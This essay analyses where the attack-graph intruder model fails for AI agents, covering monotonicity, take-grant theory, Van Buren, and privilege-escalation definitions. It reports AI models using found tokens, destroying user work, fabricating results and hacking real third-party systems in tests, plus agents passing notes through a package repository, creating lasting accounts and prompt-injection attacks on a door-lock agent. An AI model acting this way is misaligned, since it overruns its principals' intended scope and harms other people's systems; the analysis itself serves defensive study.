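# Where the intruder analogy fails for goal-directed AI agents

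## The intruder model and the attack graph

In computer security, an intruder is someone who acts in a system without any right to be there. Organisations plan much of their computer security around an intruder who gets in somewhere, often somewhere unimportant, and works from there to a target. Since the late 1990s, researchers have formalised this model as the attack graph, which maps the steps by which someone with one kind of access could obtain another. Security teams use attack graphs to predict how far an intruder would get and to choose which gaps to close first.

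AI agents now work inside the same systems. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by running commands and using tools. In a single job it might read a folder of documents, change some code and query a database. Most of this requires credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens a computer uses to identify who is asking. The agent's principal, the person or organisation that sets the task, deliberately supplies them. The credentials, together with the accounts and permissions that go with them, make up the agent's grant. An agent therefore starts inside the system with a login, but its access can still grow as it works, as an intruder's does. Whether the same maps can predict how far it will grow depends on what their designers assumed about intruders.

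### How an intrusion runs

An intrusion begins with a foothold, the first machine or account that the intruder controls. Intruders often get it with an exploit, a way of using a flaw in software to do what the system's rules forbid. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, which draws on the cases that Google's incident-response business investigated during 2025, 32% of intrusions began with an exploit. SecurityWeek, reporting the same data, puts stolen credentials at 9% and email phishing, in which a message tricks an employee into running a program or giving up a password, at 6%. The phished laptop, the textbook example of a foothold, is therefore not the most common one. Most of what follows applies however the intruder gets in.

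A foothold is rarely worth much in itself. A laptop in the accounts department holds some spreadsheets, but it also holds saved passwords, open sessions and tokens, which let the intruder act as the employee wherever she has an account. If her account doesn't give him the access he needs, he looks for one that does. This is called privilege escalation, and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists software flaws and misconfigured machines among the common ways to achieve it.

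The intruder then attempts lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised account or machine to others in the same environment. MITRE, the non-profit that maintains a standard catalogue of intruder techniques, describes this as exploring the network to find the target, then pivoting through several systems and accounts to reach it. Intruders can bring their own remote-control software or use legitimate credentials and tools already on the machines, which MITRE notes may be stealthier.

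All of this takes time, and someone may notice at any point. Mandiant's median time from break-in to discovery was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get themselves hired under false names. *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (Mandiant, 2026) attributes the rise largely to these two groups, and notes that the intruders who stay longest often hide in devices at the network's edge that keep few records. In other cases, one group breaks in and passes the access to a second, so "the intruder" may be a simplification for two groups and a script. According to SecurityWeek, the median time for that hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

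In *Mythos, Machine-Speed Exploitation, and the Growing Importance of Identity Attack Paths* (2026), the security company SpecterOps separates two questions that people often confuse: where an attacker can get in, and what the attacker can reach from there. Attack graphs are mainly used to answer the second. A flaw in a popular product exists wherever that product runs, but the routes inward from it depend on how each organisation has set up its accounts and permissions, so the same flaw can do little harm in one firm and great harm in another. SpecterOps sells software for mapping those routes and has an interest in presenting them as important, but the distinction is sound regardless.

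### What an attack graph is

Each node in an attack graph is a state of access. It describes which machines and accounts the intruder controls at one moment, at what level, and the facts about the network that bear on his next move. Each edge is a single step from one state to another, with preconditions that must hold before he can take it and effects that hold afterwards.

The usual formal definition of an attack graph comes from a 2002 paper by Sheyner and others, reprinted in Longstaff and Wing's *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (2004). The graph is a tuple *G* = (*S*, *τ*, *S*₀, *S*ₛ), where *S* is a set of states, *τ* ⊆ *S* × *S* is the set of possible steps between them, *S*₀ contains the states in which the intruder might begin, and *S*ₛ contains the states in which he has succeeded. An attack is any path from a state in *S*₀ to a state in *S*ₛ. Reachability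 means that such a path exists or, more generally, that some chain of steps leads from a starting point to a given resource.

As an example, a small firm has a shared drive where all staff keep documents, a code repository for the software it sells, a build server and a customer database. The build server turns each new version of the code into a running product by running whatever anyone commits to the repository. It also holds the database password, because new versions sometimes change how the database stores records. Only the engineers can write to the repository, and only from machines on the firm's network. Some months ago, an engineer saved a deployment key, a credential that lets its holder write to the repository, in a file on the shared drive so that a colleague could use it, and the file is still there.

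An intruder wants the customer records. He has the email address of someone in accounts.

| Step | What he needs first | What he gains |
|---|---|---|
| Send a phishing email | The address | Commands on her laptop |
| Copy her saved password | Commands on the laptop | Her login |
| Open the shared drive | Her login | The files on the drive |
| Search the files | The files on the drive | The deployment key |
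| Connect to the repository | The key, and a machine on the firm's network | Write access to the code |
| Commit a short script | Write access to the code | Commands on the build server |
| Use the stored database password | Commands on the build server | The customer records |

An intruder can reach the database starting from an email address. Someone checking one system at a time would probably miss this, because the accounts clerk has no access to the code and the engineers have no reason to think about her laptop. The graph also shows the simplest repair, which is to delete the file containing the key and cancel the key. This removes the only path to the database, even though the laptop is as easy to phish as before.

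After the phishing email, no step in this chain uses a software flaw. The drive opens for a valid login and the build server runs a commit, as their owners configured them to. SpecterOps describes a similar route, from a developer's machine through source control and automated workflows to a cloud account and the live product, and says each step may look ordinary on its own. The first attack graphs mostly mapped software flaws. Some newer ones map permissions instead, and SpecterOps' *(Why) IAM demands an #AttackGraph First Approach* (2025) defines an attack graph as a map of control relationships.

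### Origins

Before there were tools to generate attack graphs, people drew them by hand. Much of this work fell to red teams, the specialists whom organisations employ to attack their own systems. In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing (2002) describe red teams drawing "gigantic attack graphs" by hand and call the work tedious and error-prone. *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, by Sheyner and Wing, reproduces a hand-drawn graph from a red team at Sandia, a US national laboratory.

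The first well-known method for producing the graphs automatically also came from Sandia. In *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998), Phillips and Swiler proposed a program that would combine a library of known attacks broken into single steps, a description of the network, and a profile of the attacker's skills and equipment. (They credit the basic idea to a colleague, Fred Cohen.) The program would start from a goal, find every step that ends there, work out what each step requires, and continue backwards until it reached something the attacker already had. Each edge could carry a weight, such as the effort required of the attacker. The system was more a design than a working product, and Phillips and Swiler admitted that they had not yet generated a graph of realistic size.

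Sheyner and his co-authors went further in 2002 by using a model checker, a program that engineers use to prove that a circuit or protocol can never enter a forbidden state. They gave it a model of a network, defined the forbidden state as "the intruder controls the database machine", and modified the program to return a graph of every sequence of steps that leads there. This took about five seconds for a toy network of two target machines behind a firewall, with four kinds of attack step. When they added two machines and four more kinds of step, the graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges and took two hours to compute.

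### Monotonicity

The trouble is that each state is a combination of facts about the network. If there are *n* facts, each either true or false, there are 2ⁿ possible states. The seven gains in the table above allow 128. The enlarged network of 2002 had only a handful of machines but needed 229 such facts, although the intruder could bring about only 6,190 of the possible states. Analysing an office with a few hundred machines this way was out of the question.

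Later in 2002, Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik removed the obstacle with a single assumption, monotonicity, in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*. Under this assumption, no action the intruder takes interferes with his ability to take another. He keeps whatever he gains, and no step requires him to lack anything, so, they write, "the attacker never needs to backtrack".

This changes the computation completely. If he never loses anything, the order in which he collects his gains makes no difference, and there is no need to keep track of combinations. One growing list will do. Call the facts that hold at the start *U*₀. In each round, go through all the steps, pick out those whose preconditions are already on the list, and add their effects:

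*U*ₙ = *U*ₙ₋₁ ∪ {effects of every step whose preconditions all lie in *U*ₙ₋₁}

The procedure stops when a round adds nothing, and the list then contains exactly the facts the intruder can reach. In the example firm, the laptop goes on the list in the first round, the key in the fourth and the customer records in the seventh. With |*A*| facts and |*E*| possible steps, there can be at most |*A*| rounds, since each must add at least one fact. Ammann and colleagues show that the total work grows no faster than |*A*|² · |*E*|, so the running time is polynomial in the size of the network, where it had been exponential. For the network that had produced 5,948 nodes, their structure needs at most 229, one for each fact.

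Ammann and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is not strictly true. In one of their examples, an exploit gives the intruder full control of a machine but crashes the login service he came in through. In another, the exploit uses up a network port that he might want later. They argue that a competent attacker works around such problems by restarting the service or switching the port between the two uses. They add that their laboratory had spent over a year encoding exploits from courses for penetration testers without meeting a worse case, though they call this "hardly a guarantee".

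The larger omission, which the paper covers in two sentences, is that an intruder may be caught and lose access: "we don't model such scenarios". Suppose the clerk in accounts reports the strange email on the day the intruder finds the key, and a technician wipes her laptop. The intruder has the key but no longer has a machine on the firm's network to use it from, yet the list still ends with the customer records. This error is acceptable to a defender who wants to know the worst that could happen, because it overstates the intruder's reach.

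Assuming monotonicity allowed the method to scale. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) expressed the possible steps as two dozen general rules, each stating which conditions together give an intruder a particular kind of new access, and applied them to the output of ordinary vulnerability scanners. For example, one rule is that anyone who can run programs on one machine can contact any other machine that the network lets the first one reach. MulVAL analysed a simulated network of 2,000 machines in 15.8 seconds on a desktop computer of the time.

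Ou and colleagues also tried MulVAL on part of a real network with about seven hundred users. The scanner found four flaws on the users' workstations. MulVAL showed that only one of them let an outsider in, and the administrators patched it. The other three were useful only to someone who could already run programs on those workstations. Only trusted users could do that, so the analysis reported no remaining violation, and Ou and colleagues concluded that the administrators could leave the three flaws unpatched and avoid a reboot. That was sensible advice in 2005. MulVAL's exploit rules also require that the person taking the step be malicious, which in practice means that he comes from a part of the network where malicious people might be. An agent with a login on one of those workstations could already run programs there, so it could use the three flaws, but nobody would have entered it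 as malicious.

### Five assumptions about the intruder

An attack graph describes a network, but analysts decide what to include in it and how to interpret it based on assumptions about the attacker. Five of these assumptions are reasonable for a human intruder but uncertain for an AI agent.

1. The intruder starts without rights. In the 2002 model he has full control of his own computer, outside the firewall, and no access to any other. Phillips and Swiler did allow for attacks that begin inside the network, though still by someone whose purpose is to attack it.

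2. Each gain defeats a control. The graphs have always contained some ordinary actions. Phillips and Swiler include whatever a normal user can do, once the intruder has taken over that user's account, and one of the four attack steps of 2002 is a plain remote login, "usually a legitimate action performed by regular users". It counts as an attack because an intruder is the one logging in, on the strength of a trust relationship that he set up himself by abusing a file server.

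3. He must hide. In the 2002 example an alarm system watches the traffic between the outside world and the two target machines, and the intruder succeeds only if he never sets it off. That requirement dictates his route. He could attack the database machine directly from outside, but the quiet way is to take the other machine first, because nothing monitors the traffic between the two.

4. He came for a target. A graph that a program builds backwards from a goal leaves out every state from which the intruder cannot reach that goal, however much access it might involve. This is a choice and not a necessity: MulVAL can also run with no goal at all and list everything that each person could get at.

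5. He takes any open path and keeps what he gains. The model checker tries every step whose preconditions hold, and a resource counts as reachable if a single chain leads to it, whether or not anyone would bother to follow it. Phillips and Swiler wrote that they did "not expect to model human behavior at this point". Monotonicity supplies the rest, since an intruder has no reason to hand back a password.

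## Permitted, intended and forbidden actions

An intruder has no right to be in a system, so anything he does there is wrong by definition. An AI agent has been given permissions, and much of what it does is what somebody asked for. The labels "authorised" and "unauthorised" are too coarse for its actions, because an agent can stay within its permissions and still do something its principal would never have agreed to.

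### Permission, scope and authority

A permission is what a system technically lets a credential do. Suppose the head of accounts at the example firm asks an agent to check last month's invoices against the bank statements, and gives it an ordinary staff login, which opens the whole shared drive. The agent can then read the invoices and also a folder of salary letters that someone should have kept elsewhere.

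Scope is what the principal meant the agent to do with its grant. Here it covers the invoices and the statements, and probably a few other documents that explain them. The head of accounts did not mention the salary letters, since nobody lists everything a task excludes. The drive stores a list of which logins may open which folders, but not the reasons for that access. Part of the scope may be in the agent's instructions, and part may be known only to the principal. Some of it may be undecided, because she may never have considered whether the agent should correct a wrong invoice or only report it.

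Authority is everything an actor can bring about, including through others. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a doctoral thesis on secure programming, gives the example of two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to write to a file that lists a machine's user accounts. Bob has no permission on that file but can send messages to Alice, and Alice writes whatever Bob requests. Bob therefore has the authority to change the file. This authority depends partly on who may contact whom and partly on how Alice behaves. If Alice were programmed to refuse Bob's requests, Bob would lose the authority even though no permission had changed.

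Behaviour is hard to predict, so analysts often use the arrangement of permissions alone to work out a bound on what a program can do. According to Miller, such a bound can give a reliable "no" or a "maybe", but never a reliable "yes". He accepts that treating every program as hostile, as this method does, is safe, but objects that it ignores programs written to restrict access, such as an Alice who checks each request first. Miller's own definitions were informal. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote, proposed formal ones, with separate bounds for what a program can do now and what it might eventually do.

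An agent can have a good deal of authority because the programs and people around it do what it asks. The accounts agent cannot edit the firm's code, but it can email an engineer about a rounding error, and the engineer may fix it. Authority does not depend on purpose. Bob has the same authority whether he wants to correct a misspelt name or make himself an administrator, so a complete map of authority would still leave out scope.

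### Four classes of action

Three tests, applied in order, are enough to sort an agent's actions. An action that depended on a flaw in software is an exploit. If the action did not depend on a flaw, but the agent used a working credential that was not part of its grant, it acted with a found credential. If the agent used only its grant, the action was permitted, and it was in scope if the principal meant the agent to do it and out of scope if not.

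| Class | What the accounts agent might do | What the system records |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted and in scope | Open the invoices folder | A valid login opening a folder it may open |
| Permitted but out of scope | Open the salary letters | A valid login opening a folder it may open |
| Found credential | Take the deployment key from the file on the drive and correct the invoice template in the code | A valid key writing to the repository |
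| Exploit | Use a flaw in the drive's software to open the directors' folder, which its login cannot open | Depends on the flaw, and possibly nothing |

The records for the invoices and for the salary letters are identical, so only someone who knows what the task was can tell them apart.

An intruder has no actions in the top two rows. He can email the accounts clerk, as anyone can, but once she runs his program he is working under her login, which nobody gave him. Attack graphs could therefore leave out scope, because a defender facing a stolen login needs to know what it opens, not what its owner was supposed to use it for. An agent's work starts in the top row and can go wrong by moving into the second, without any change in the agent's access.

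Miller's account of authority helps classify found credentials. In the system he describes, programs on different machines refer to each other by long random numbers. He calls these Swiss numbers because knowing one is enough to get access, as in the popular idea of a Swiss bank account. A deployment key works the same way, so an agent that can read the file on the shared drive arguably has authority over the code repository even before it uses the key. In Miller's scheme, though, a secret spreads only when someone who knows it chooses to share it. The engineer at the example firm meant to share the key with one colleague but made it available to everyone with a staff login. Exploits fall outside Miller's account of authority, because it covers only what programs can do while they work as specified.

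### Hard cases

Real incidents do not always fit one row. The *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with its Claude Opus 4.6 model in February describes several. Before the release, Anthropic staff used versions of the model for everyday work and reported anything that worried or surprised them.

In one case, a user asked the model to make a pull request on the code-hosting site GitHub, which is a proposal to merge a change into shared code. The model had no GitHub login. It could have asked the user to log in, but instead it searched, found a personal access token that someone had misplaced on an internal system, and used it. Anthropic states that the model knew the token belonged to a different user.

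The agent used a colleague's token to do the work, which is a very clear case of a found credential, but the result was exactly what the user wanted. An agent's permissions are usually wider than its scope, but here they were narrower, because the user intended something that the grant did not allow. A check on outcomes alone would have passed the work despite the use of the token.

The other case is harder. The model needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool to do so. It found a token for Slack, a workplace messaging service, on the computer where it was running. It then used a standard command-line program to post a question in a public channel, from its user's account, to a Slack bot that answers from the knowledge base. Anthropic adds that the model had intentionally been given broad permissions on that computer.

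Whether the Slack token was part of the grant depends on what the user handed over. If the user handed over the computer and everything on it, the model used only what it had been given, and the remaining question is whether the user wanted it to post publicly under their name. If the user only let the model use the computer for a task, the token was a credential it found. The second reading seems better, because a grant covers what the principal deliberately gave, and few people remember which tokens are on their disk. Anthropic also lists the case under irresponsible acquisition of tokens. Still, a single sentence from the user beforehand could have changed whether the token was part of the grant. The Alice and Bob case is also relevant here, because the model never obtained permission to search the knowledge base. The bot had that permission and did the searching.

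In several other reports from the same period, the model used no extra credential. In one, it thought a process it had started was broken and shut down every process belonging to the current user. In another, it destroyed a user's earlier changes in a code repository. In a third, it used a feature of an internal tool in an unsupported way, which required a setting whose name included the words DO_NOT_USE_FOR_SOMETHING_ELSE_OR_YOU_WILL_BE_FIRED. Unusually, the limit was written where the agent would see it. The system permitted all of these actions, but they were out of scope.

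It is hard to tell how common any of this is. Anthropic had an older model, Opus 4.5, check about 10% of the new model's actions in internal coding work. The check found "occasional incidents" of the same kinds, including aggressive acquisition of tokens, but the company gives no rate. It judged the new model about as trustworthy overall as the old one. A further risk report on Opus 4.6, quoted by NDTV, repeated the point about tokens and put the overall risk at "very low but not negligible".

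Anthropic's later disclosures are a poor guide to whether the habit has faded in office work, because they concern a different setting. Anthropic regularly tests its models on simulated attacks, and in 2026 it disclosed that some of these tests had reached real organisations because of configuration mistakes. SecurityWeek reports that in one test, Opus 4.6 got into a third party's system that it believed was part of the exercise, found a password stored there and used it to gain administrator-level access. Later models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Opus 4.7 recognised it had reached live systems and carried on, that Mythos 5 suspected as much but convinced itself it was still in a simulation, and that the latest internal research model stopped. These incidents are too few, and their conditions too unusual, to establish a trend.

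The tests raise two problems for the classes. First, an exploit can be in scope, because the task is to break into the designated target. The three questions still put such an exploit in the bottom row, which correctly describes how the agent got in but doesn't show whether it is to blame. Second, a principal can only grant access that it has the right to give. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), when the internal research model could not reach its fictional target, it scanned roughly 9,000 others and compromised one company's internet-facing application. Anthropic could not have authorized that access, however it had worded the task.

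### Gates up or down

Employers had trouble with people using permitted access for out-of-scope purposes long before AI agents existed. American appeals courts disagreed for about two decades over whether a person who misuses a computer he is entitled to use commits a federal crime, until the US Supreme Court settled most of the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). An acquaintance working with the FBI had offered Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, around $5,000 to look up a licence plate. Van Buren ran the search with his own valid login, although his department had trained him not to use the database for personal purposes. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

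The Act applies to anyone who accesses a computer without authorisation or "exceeds authorized access", which it defines as using authorised access to obtain or alter information that one "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that this definition depends on which parts of the computer a user may access. A user who may open Folder Y does not break this provision by opening it for a bad reason, but he does break it by getting into Folder X if that folder is closed to him. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". Van Buren won because he was allowed to access the information he obtained, though the Court agreed that he had plainly flouted his department's policy.

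A clerk who read the salary letters out of curiosity would therefore probably not have exceeded authorised access, provided that only technical barriers count as closed gates. The Supreme Court declined in a footnote to decide whether limits in contracts and policies also count. *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, a legal commentary, notes lingering uncertainty over cease-and-desist letters and terms of service, but predicts that courts will read the gate metaphor narrowly. An instruction in an agent's prompt to stay out of the salary folder is likewise a written limit that no technical barrier enforces.

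Found credentials are a harder case. Lawfare reads another footnote as suggesting that the test might depend on authentication, such as whether someone got past a password gate with the correct credentials. That doesn't settle whether someone is authorised when they use a colleague's working credentials. The same footnote may point to an answer, since it cites the Act's ban on selling passwords "through which a computer may be accessed without authorization". The phrase implies that a person can enter with a working password and still lack authorisation.

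Justice Thomas, dissenting, argued that a right to use someone else's property always depends on the circumstances. A valet may take a customer's car to park it, but not for a joyride. Thomas also objected that, under the majority's reading, an employee who is allowed to delete any given file in some situation could delete every file minutes before resigning and be immune under this provision, while one who plays solitaire would be a criminal if his employer had put the games folder off limits to everyone. The majority relied mainly on the statute's wording, and added that under the government's reading an employee who checks the news on a work computer would be a criminal.

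The valet analogy describes what goes wrong with agents better than the gates analogy does, though the gates better describe what computers can prevent. The majority had good reasons for keeping petty misuse out of the criminal law, but those reasons don't justify a firm ignoring it when deciding what its agents may do. The comparison with Van Buren himself is limited because he knew the rule and broke it for money, whereas the model with the GitHub token was doing its user's task. The statute also requires intentional access, and the Supreme Court did not have to consider whether software can intend anything or when its principal is responsible for what it does.

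### The minimal set

Another approach is to define escalation by the task, so that permissions drop out altogether. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, count as privilege escalation any action beyond the minimum needed to fulfil the user's intent. Let Θ be the set of all actions open to the agents in a system, including both uses of a tool and messages to other agents, and let *T*(*q*) ⊆ Θ be the minimal set of actions required to resolve a request *q*. An agent escalates if, at any point while handling *q*, it takes an action *τ* such that

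*τ* ∉ *T*(*q*)

The details passed to a tool are part of the action, so unlocking a door for one person is a different action from unlocking it for another.

This definition covers many actions that a permission check would miss. Ji and colleagues demonstrate an attack in which a homeowner asks an agent to give her daughter access to the front door, explaining that the daughter's ID is in a recent message. An attacker has added a line with a different ID to that message. The agent uses the right tools in the right order, with every permission it needs, and gives the attacker access. In another of their attacks, a web-search agent that cannot control the lock tells the lock agent to open the door, as in the Alice and Bob example. The definition also covers the salary letters, whether or not an attacker is involved.

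The definition also covers a lot of ordinary work. An agent that lists a folder to find the right file, opens a document that turns out to be irrelevant, or checks a total by a second method has gone beyond the minimum, unless the minimum is defined generously. Anthropic counts proper file reading and cross-referencing of results as improvements in Opus 4.6, but on a strict reading much of that is escalation. The minimal set is also not always unique, since two documents may contain the same figure and an agent needs only one.

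The definition is weakest when the task is blocked. The model in the GitHub case had no login, so no action within its grant could produce a pull request. If the found token was the only way to make one, using it was required to resolve the request and belongs in *T*(*q*), so it was not escalation. If the person drawing up the set rules out other people's tokens, no set of permitted actions resolves the request and *T*(*q*) does not exist. Whether using the token was escalation therefore depends on a judgement about scope that the definition does not supply. Asking the user to log in was the right thing to do, but it cannot be in *T*(*q*) because the formal model treats replies to the user separately from actions.

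Ji and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They call the minimal set "oracle-defined", meaning that an all-knowing judge supplies it, and say that it is often unknown in advance. Their defence system, SEAgent, therefore does without it. SEAgent tracks how information flows between tools and agents and blocks suspicious patterns, such as unvetted outside text leading to a sensitive action. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tests, planted instructions succeeded against an unprotected agent 39% of the time and never against SEAgent. On a benchmark of harmless tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked none that needed one or two tools and two (about 5%) of those that needed three or more. These are good results for SEAgent's rules, but they do not measure how many harmless actions the definition itself would rule out.

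Ji and colleagues also assume that agents "do not escalate privileges unless prompted by external adversarial input". They adopt this assumption to limit the scope of their work, but their definition does not need it, because it covers any action outside the minimal set, even one the agent takes independently. The assumption is wrong as a description of how agents behave. In the two token cases, Anthropic describes a user with a task and a model without the means to do it, and mentions no attacker or planted instruction. In the company's tests of how Opus 4.6 operates a computer through its screen, when a task was broken or impossible, the model sometimes fabricated an email or created a repository that was supposed to exist already, without asking the user. The misconfigured hacking tests are weaker evidence, because the principal had asked for an attack.

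The assumption matters because SEAgent allows any action that matches none of its rules. Three of the four rules in the paper check for an untrusted source (outside text, an unvetted database or an unvetted agent), and the fourth checks for sensitive personal data leaving by email. A trusted agent that finds a colleague's token on an internal machine and uses it to finish its user's task would probably trigger none of them.

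## How access grows through permitted steps

An agent can gain access without defeating any control, because any computer system that people share needs ways to pass access on. In the intruder model, by contrast, every gain comes from defeating a control. Computer scientists studied how access grows through permitted steps some twenty years before the first attack graphs, using models with no attackers or software flaws.

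### The safety question

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a computer's protections as a table with a row for each subject, meaning a user or a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object, and a fixed set of commands can change the table. One typical command lets a file's owner share it with another user. The command checks that the person sharing the file has the "own" right to it, then enters "read" in the other user's cell for that file.

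Harrison and colleagues then asked whether some sequence of allowed commands could ever put a given right into a table cell that had lacked it. They called this the safety question, and said that a right leaks if it can spread this way. Leaks are not necessarily bad, since a system in which nobody could share a file would be of little use. But before giving away a right, a user needs to know whether it can reach people who should never have it. To check, they suggested deleting from the table every subject that the user trusts not to pass the right on, then seeing whether the right can still spread.

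No procedure can answer the safety question for every system. The proof constructs a protection system that simulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer used to study the limits of computation. Each subject stands for one cell of the machine's tape. The subject's rights over itself record the symbol in that cell and, if the machine is reading the cell, the machine's state. The commands change these rights as the machine would change its tape. One right then leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final state, and no procedure can determine for every machine whether that will happen.

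Harrison and colleagues point out that, despite this result, one can still settle the question for a particular system or a well-behaved class of systems. Much depends on whether commands can create new subjects and objects. If none can, the question can always be settled, although doing so probably takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the table.

They also gave a procedure for systems in which each command does only one thing. Their proof ignores every command that deletes a right, because commands can test whether a right is present but not whether it is absent. This is close to the monotonicity assumption that Ammann and colleagues made for attack graphs in 2002. In *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li report an error in the 1976 analysis of these one-step systems, which they trace to a faulty assumption that such systems are monotonic.

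### Take, grant, create and remove

The take-grant model gives up some generality so that it is possible to determine who could gain access to what. It represents protections as a graph in which each arrow from one node to another is labeled with a set of rights. Two of these rights, take and grant, govern how the others spread. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) gives four rules for changing the graph. In each rule, *x* is a subject, meaning a node that can act, while *y* and *z* may be subjects or passive objects such as files.

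- Take: if *x* has the take right over *y*, and *y* has some rights to *z*, then *x* can acquire any of those rights to *z*.
- Grant: if *x* has the grant right over *y*, and *x* has some rights to *z*, then *x* can give *y* any of those rights to *z*.
- Create: *x* can create a new node and have any rights over it.
- Remove: *x* can give up any of its rights over *y*.

Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, showed that under rules of this kind a program can decide, in time proportional to the size of the graph, whether a right can spread. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* dates the first such result to 1976, the same year as the undecidability proof.

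The test is simplest when every node is a subject. Then *p* can acquire a right *α* to *q* exactly when, in the starting graph, some subject *s* has *α* to *q* and a chain of take and grant arrows joins *p* to *s*. The arrows can point either way, because a subject can create an object through which rights pass in the opposite direction. Snyder gives the example of a subject *a* that can grant rights to *c* but cannot take any from it, where *c* has a right that *a* lacks. First *a* creates an object *d*, with take and grant rights over it, and gives *c* the grant right over *d*. Then *c* grants the missing right to *d*, and *a* takes it from *d*.

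For this test, which Snyder calls *can·share*, he assumes that every subject cooperates perfectly. His second test, *can·steal*, covers rights that their existing holders refuse to grant. A subject can steal a right it lacks if and only if it can acquire the take right over something that holds that right. The holder may still help in other ways because, as Snyder notes, it "could be duped into participating". He also calculates the smallest number of subjects that must act for a transfer to happen, which he calls conspiracy.

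For an intruder, *can·share* is usually far too pessimistic, since few employees would knowingly give him anything. It is more accurate for an agent, which can get help without deceiving anyone. At the example firm, the build server runs whatever the agent commits, other programs answer its requests, and the staff expect to help it when it asks.

### Authorised calls with an unauthorised result

A common way to control an agent is to check each tool call as it comes, comparing the agent's login with a list of permissions. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes a kind of growth that this misses, called semantic privilege escalation. It occurs when an agent makes a sequence of tool calls *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ such that

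effect(*a*ᵢ) is authorised for every *i*, but effect(*a*₁ ∘ *a*₂ ∘ … ∘ *a*ₙ) exceeds the intended scope

"Authorised" here means only that the agent's permissions allow the call. Chu notes that such an escalation exploits no software flaw and that access controls that evaluate one call at a time cannot detect it.

An access check that uses only the login, the action and the resource gives the same result whatever the agent did earlier. Suppose an agent needs to read the customer list for some tasks and email people outside the firm for others. If the check allows both actions, the agent can also read the list and then email it to a stranger. The firm could forbid one of the actions, but that would stop the tasks that need it. It could filter outgoing mail for customer names, but then somebody would have to think of each dangerous combination in advance.

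OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026 covers a break-in by OpenAI's own agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the report, months before the break-in, agents in training had exchanged notes through a package repository, using a shared login that OpenAI had given them for installing software. The login permitted every write, but OpenAI had not meant the repository to be used for messages.

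A check that keeps a history, as Ji and colleagues' SEAgent does, can do better. *Conflux* (2026) makes escalation a property of a single action, provided that the system has recorded everyone who influenced it. An action *a* escalates if there is some person or program *u* among those influences for which

¬*P*ₜ(*u*, *a*)

which means that *u* has no permission for *a* at the moment the agent carries it out. A sequence escalates if at least one of its actions does. If someone who may not open a door plants a sentence in a document, and an agent reads it and opens the door, that is escalation even though the agent itself has permission.

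This definition would cover Bob acting through Alice in Miller's example but not the salary letters, because the head of accounts could open that folder herself and nobody else influenced the agent. Chu's definition is broader because it refers to the intended scope, but a system that stores only permissions does not record that scope.

Chu expects the threat to come from an outsider or a partly trusted user. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) likewise describes an attacker manipulating an agent into operations that each respect every boundary but together bypass controls. But operations can combine this way without an attacker, and Chu's definition doesn't require one either. No attacker was manipulating the agents in OpenAI's training runs.

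### Four ways to gain access

An agent's access can grow in at least four ways without an exploit. The simplest is for the agent to read a credential stored somewhere it is allowed to read. In take-grant terms, the file containing the deployment key has a right to the code repository, and anyone who can open the file has the take right over the file. The agent is permitted to open the file, and the repository then checks only that the key is valid. Opus 4.6 gained access this way when it used a colleague's GitHub token.

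An agent can also write something that a stronger account will later run, as with the build server. Scheduled jobs and spreadsheet macros can work the same way. The agent gains authority, in Miller's sense, over what the stronger account does without obtaining that account's permissions. The effect may come hours later, possibly after the agent has finished its work, and the log will show the action under the stronger account's name.

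Asking a person for more access is often right, and would have been in the GitHub case. An intruder who asks usually has to pretend to be someone else, whereas an agent can explain truthfully what it is and what it needs. Any access the principal deliberately gives it becomes part of the grant, so nothing improper has happened. But the person who answers is in the position Harrison and colleagues described, about to give away a right without knowing where it may lead. Her approval also covers one request at a time, much like a per-call check. Chu lists human approval of high-impact, hard-to-reverse actions among the defences, but a request to edit an invoice template doesn't look much like one. Someone who approves it may not realise that write access to the code leads to the customer database.

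Finally, an agent with enough permissions can create new accounts, new tokens or standing approvals that let future requests through without review. This new access can outlast the original grant. If the principal cancels the agent's login when the task ends, a token the agent created with that login may still work. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents used an administrator's token to create a lasting account on the shared package repository. This is only a partial example, because the agents had obtained the token through an exploit.

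Sometimes an agent needs none of these, because its grant already includes far more than the task requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) examines agents that can choose between ordinary and administrative tools. In one scenario, a user wanted to change the limit on requests to a service in a test environment. The agent first called an administrative override that bypasses normal validation, although several ordinary tools could have done the job. In another, the user wanted to enrol a student. The agent began with an ordinary tool, received a temporary "service unavailable" error, and switched to an administrative tool without trying the remaining ordinary ones. This second agent used Qwen3-4B, a very small model by current standards, so its behaviour is weak evidence about the agents that firms are likely to trust with administrative tools. In both cases the agent's access stayed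 the same, but the agent used more of that access than it needed.

### The agent's route through the example firm

Suppose an engineer at the example firm runs an agent on a machine inside the firm's network and gives it a staff login for the shared drive and write access to the code repository. Three customers have complained that their invoices show the wrong address, and she asks the agent to find out why.

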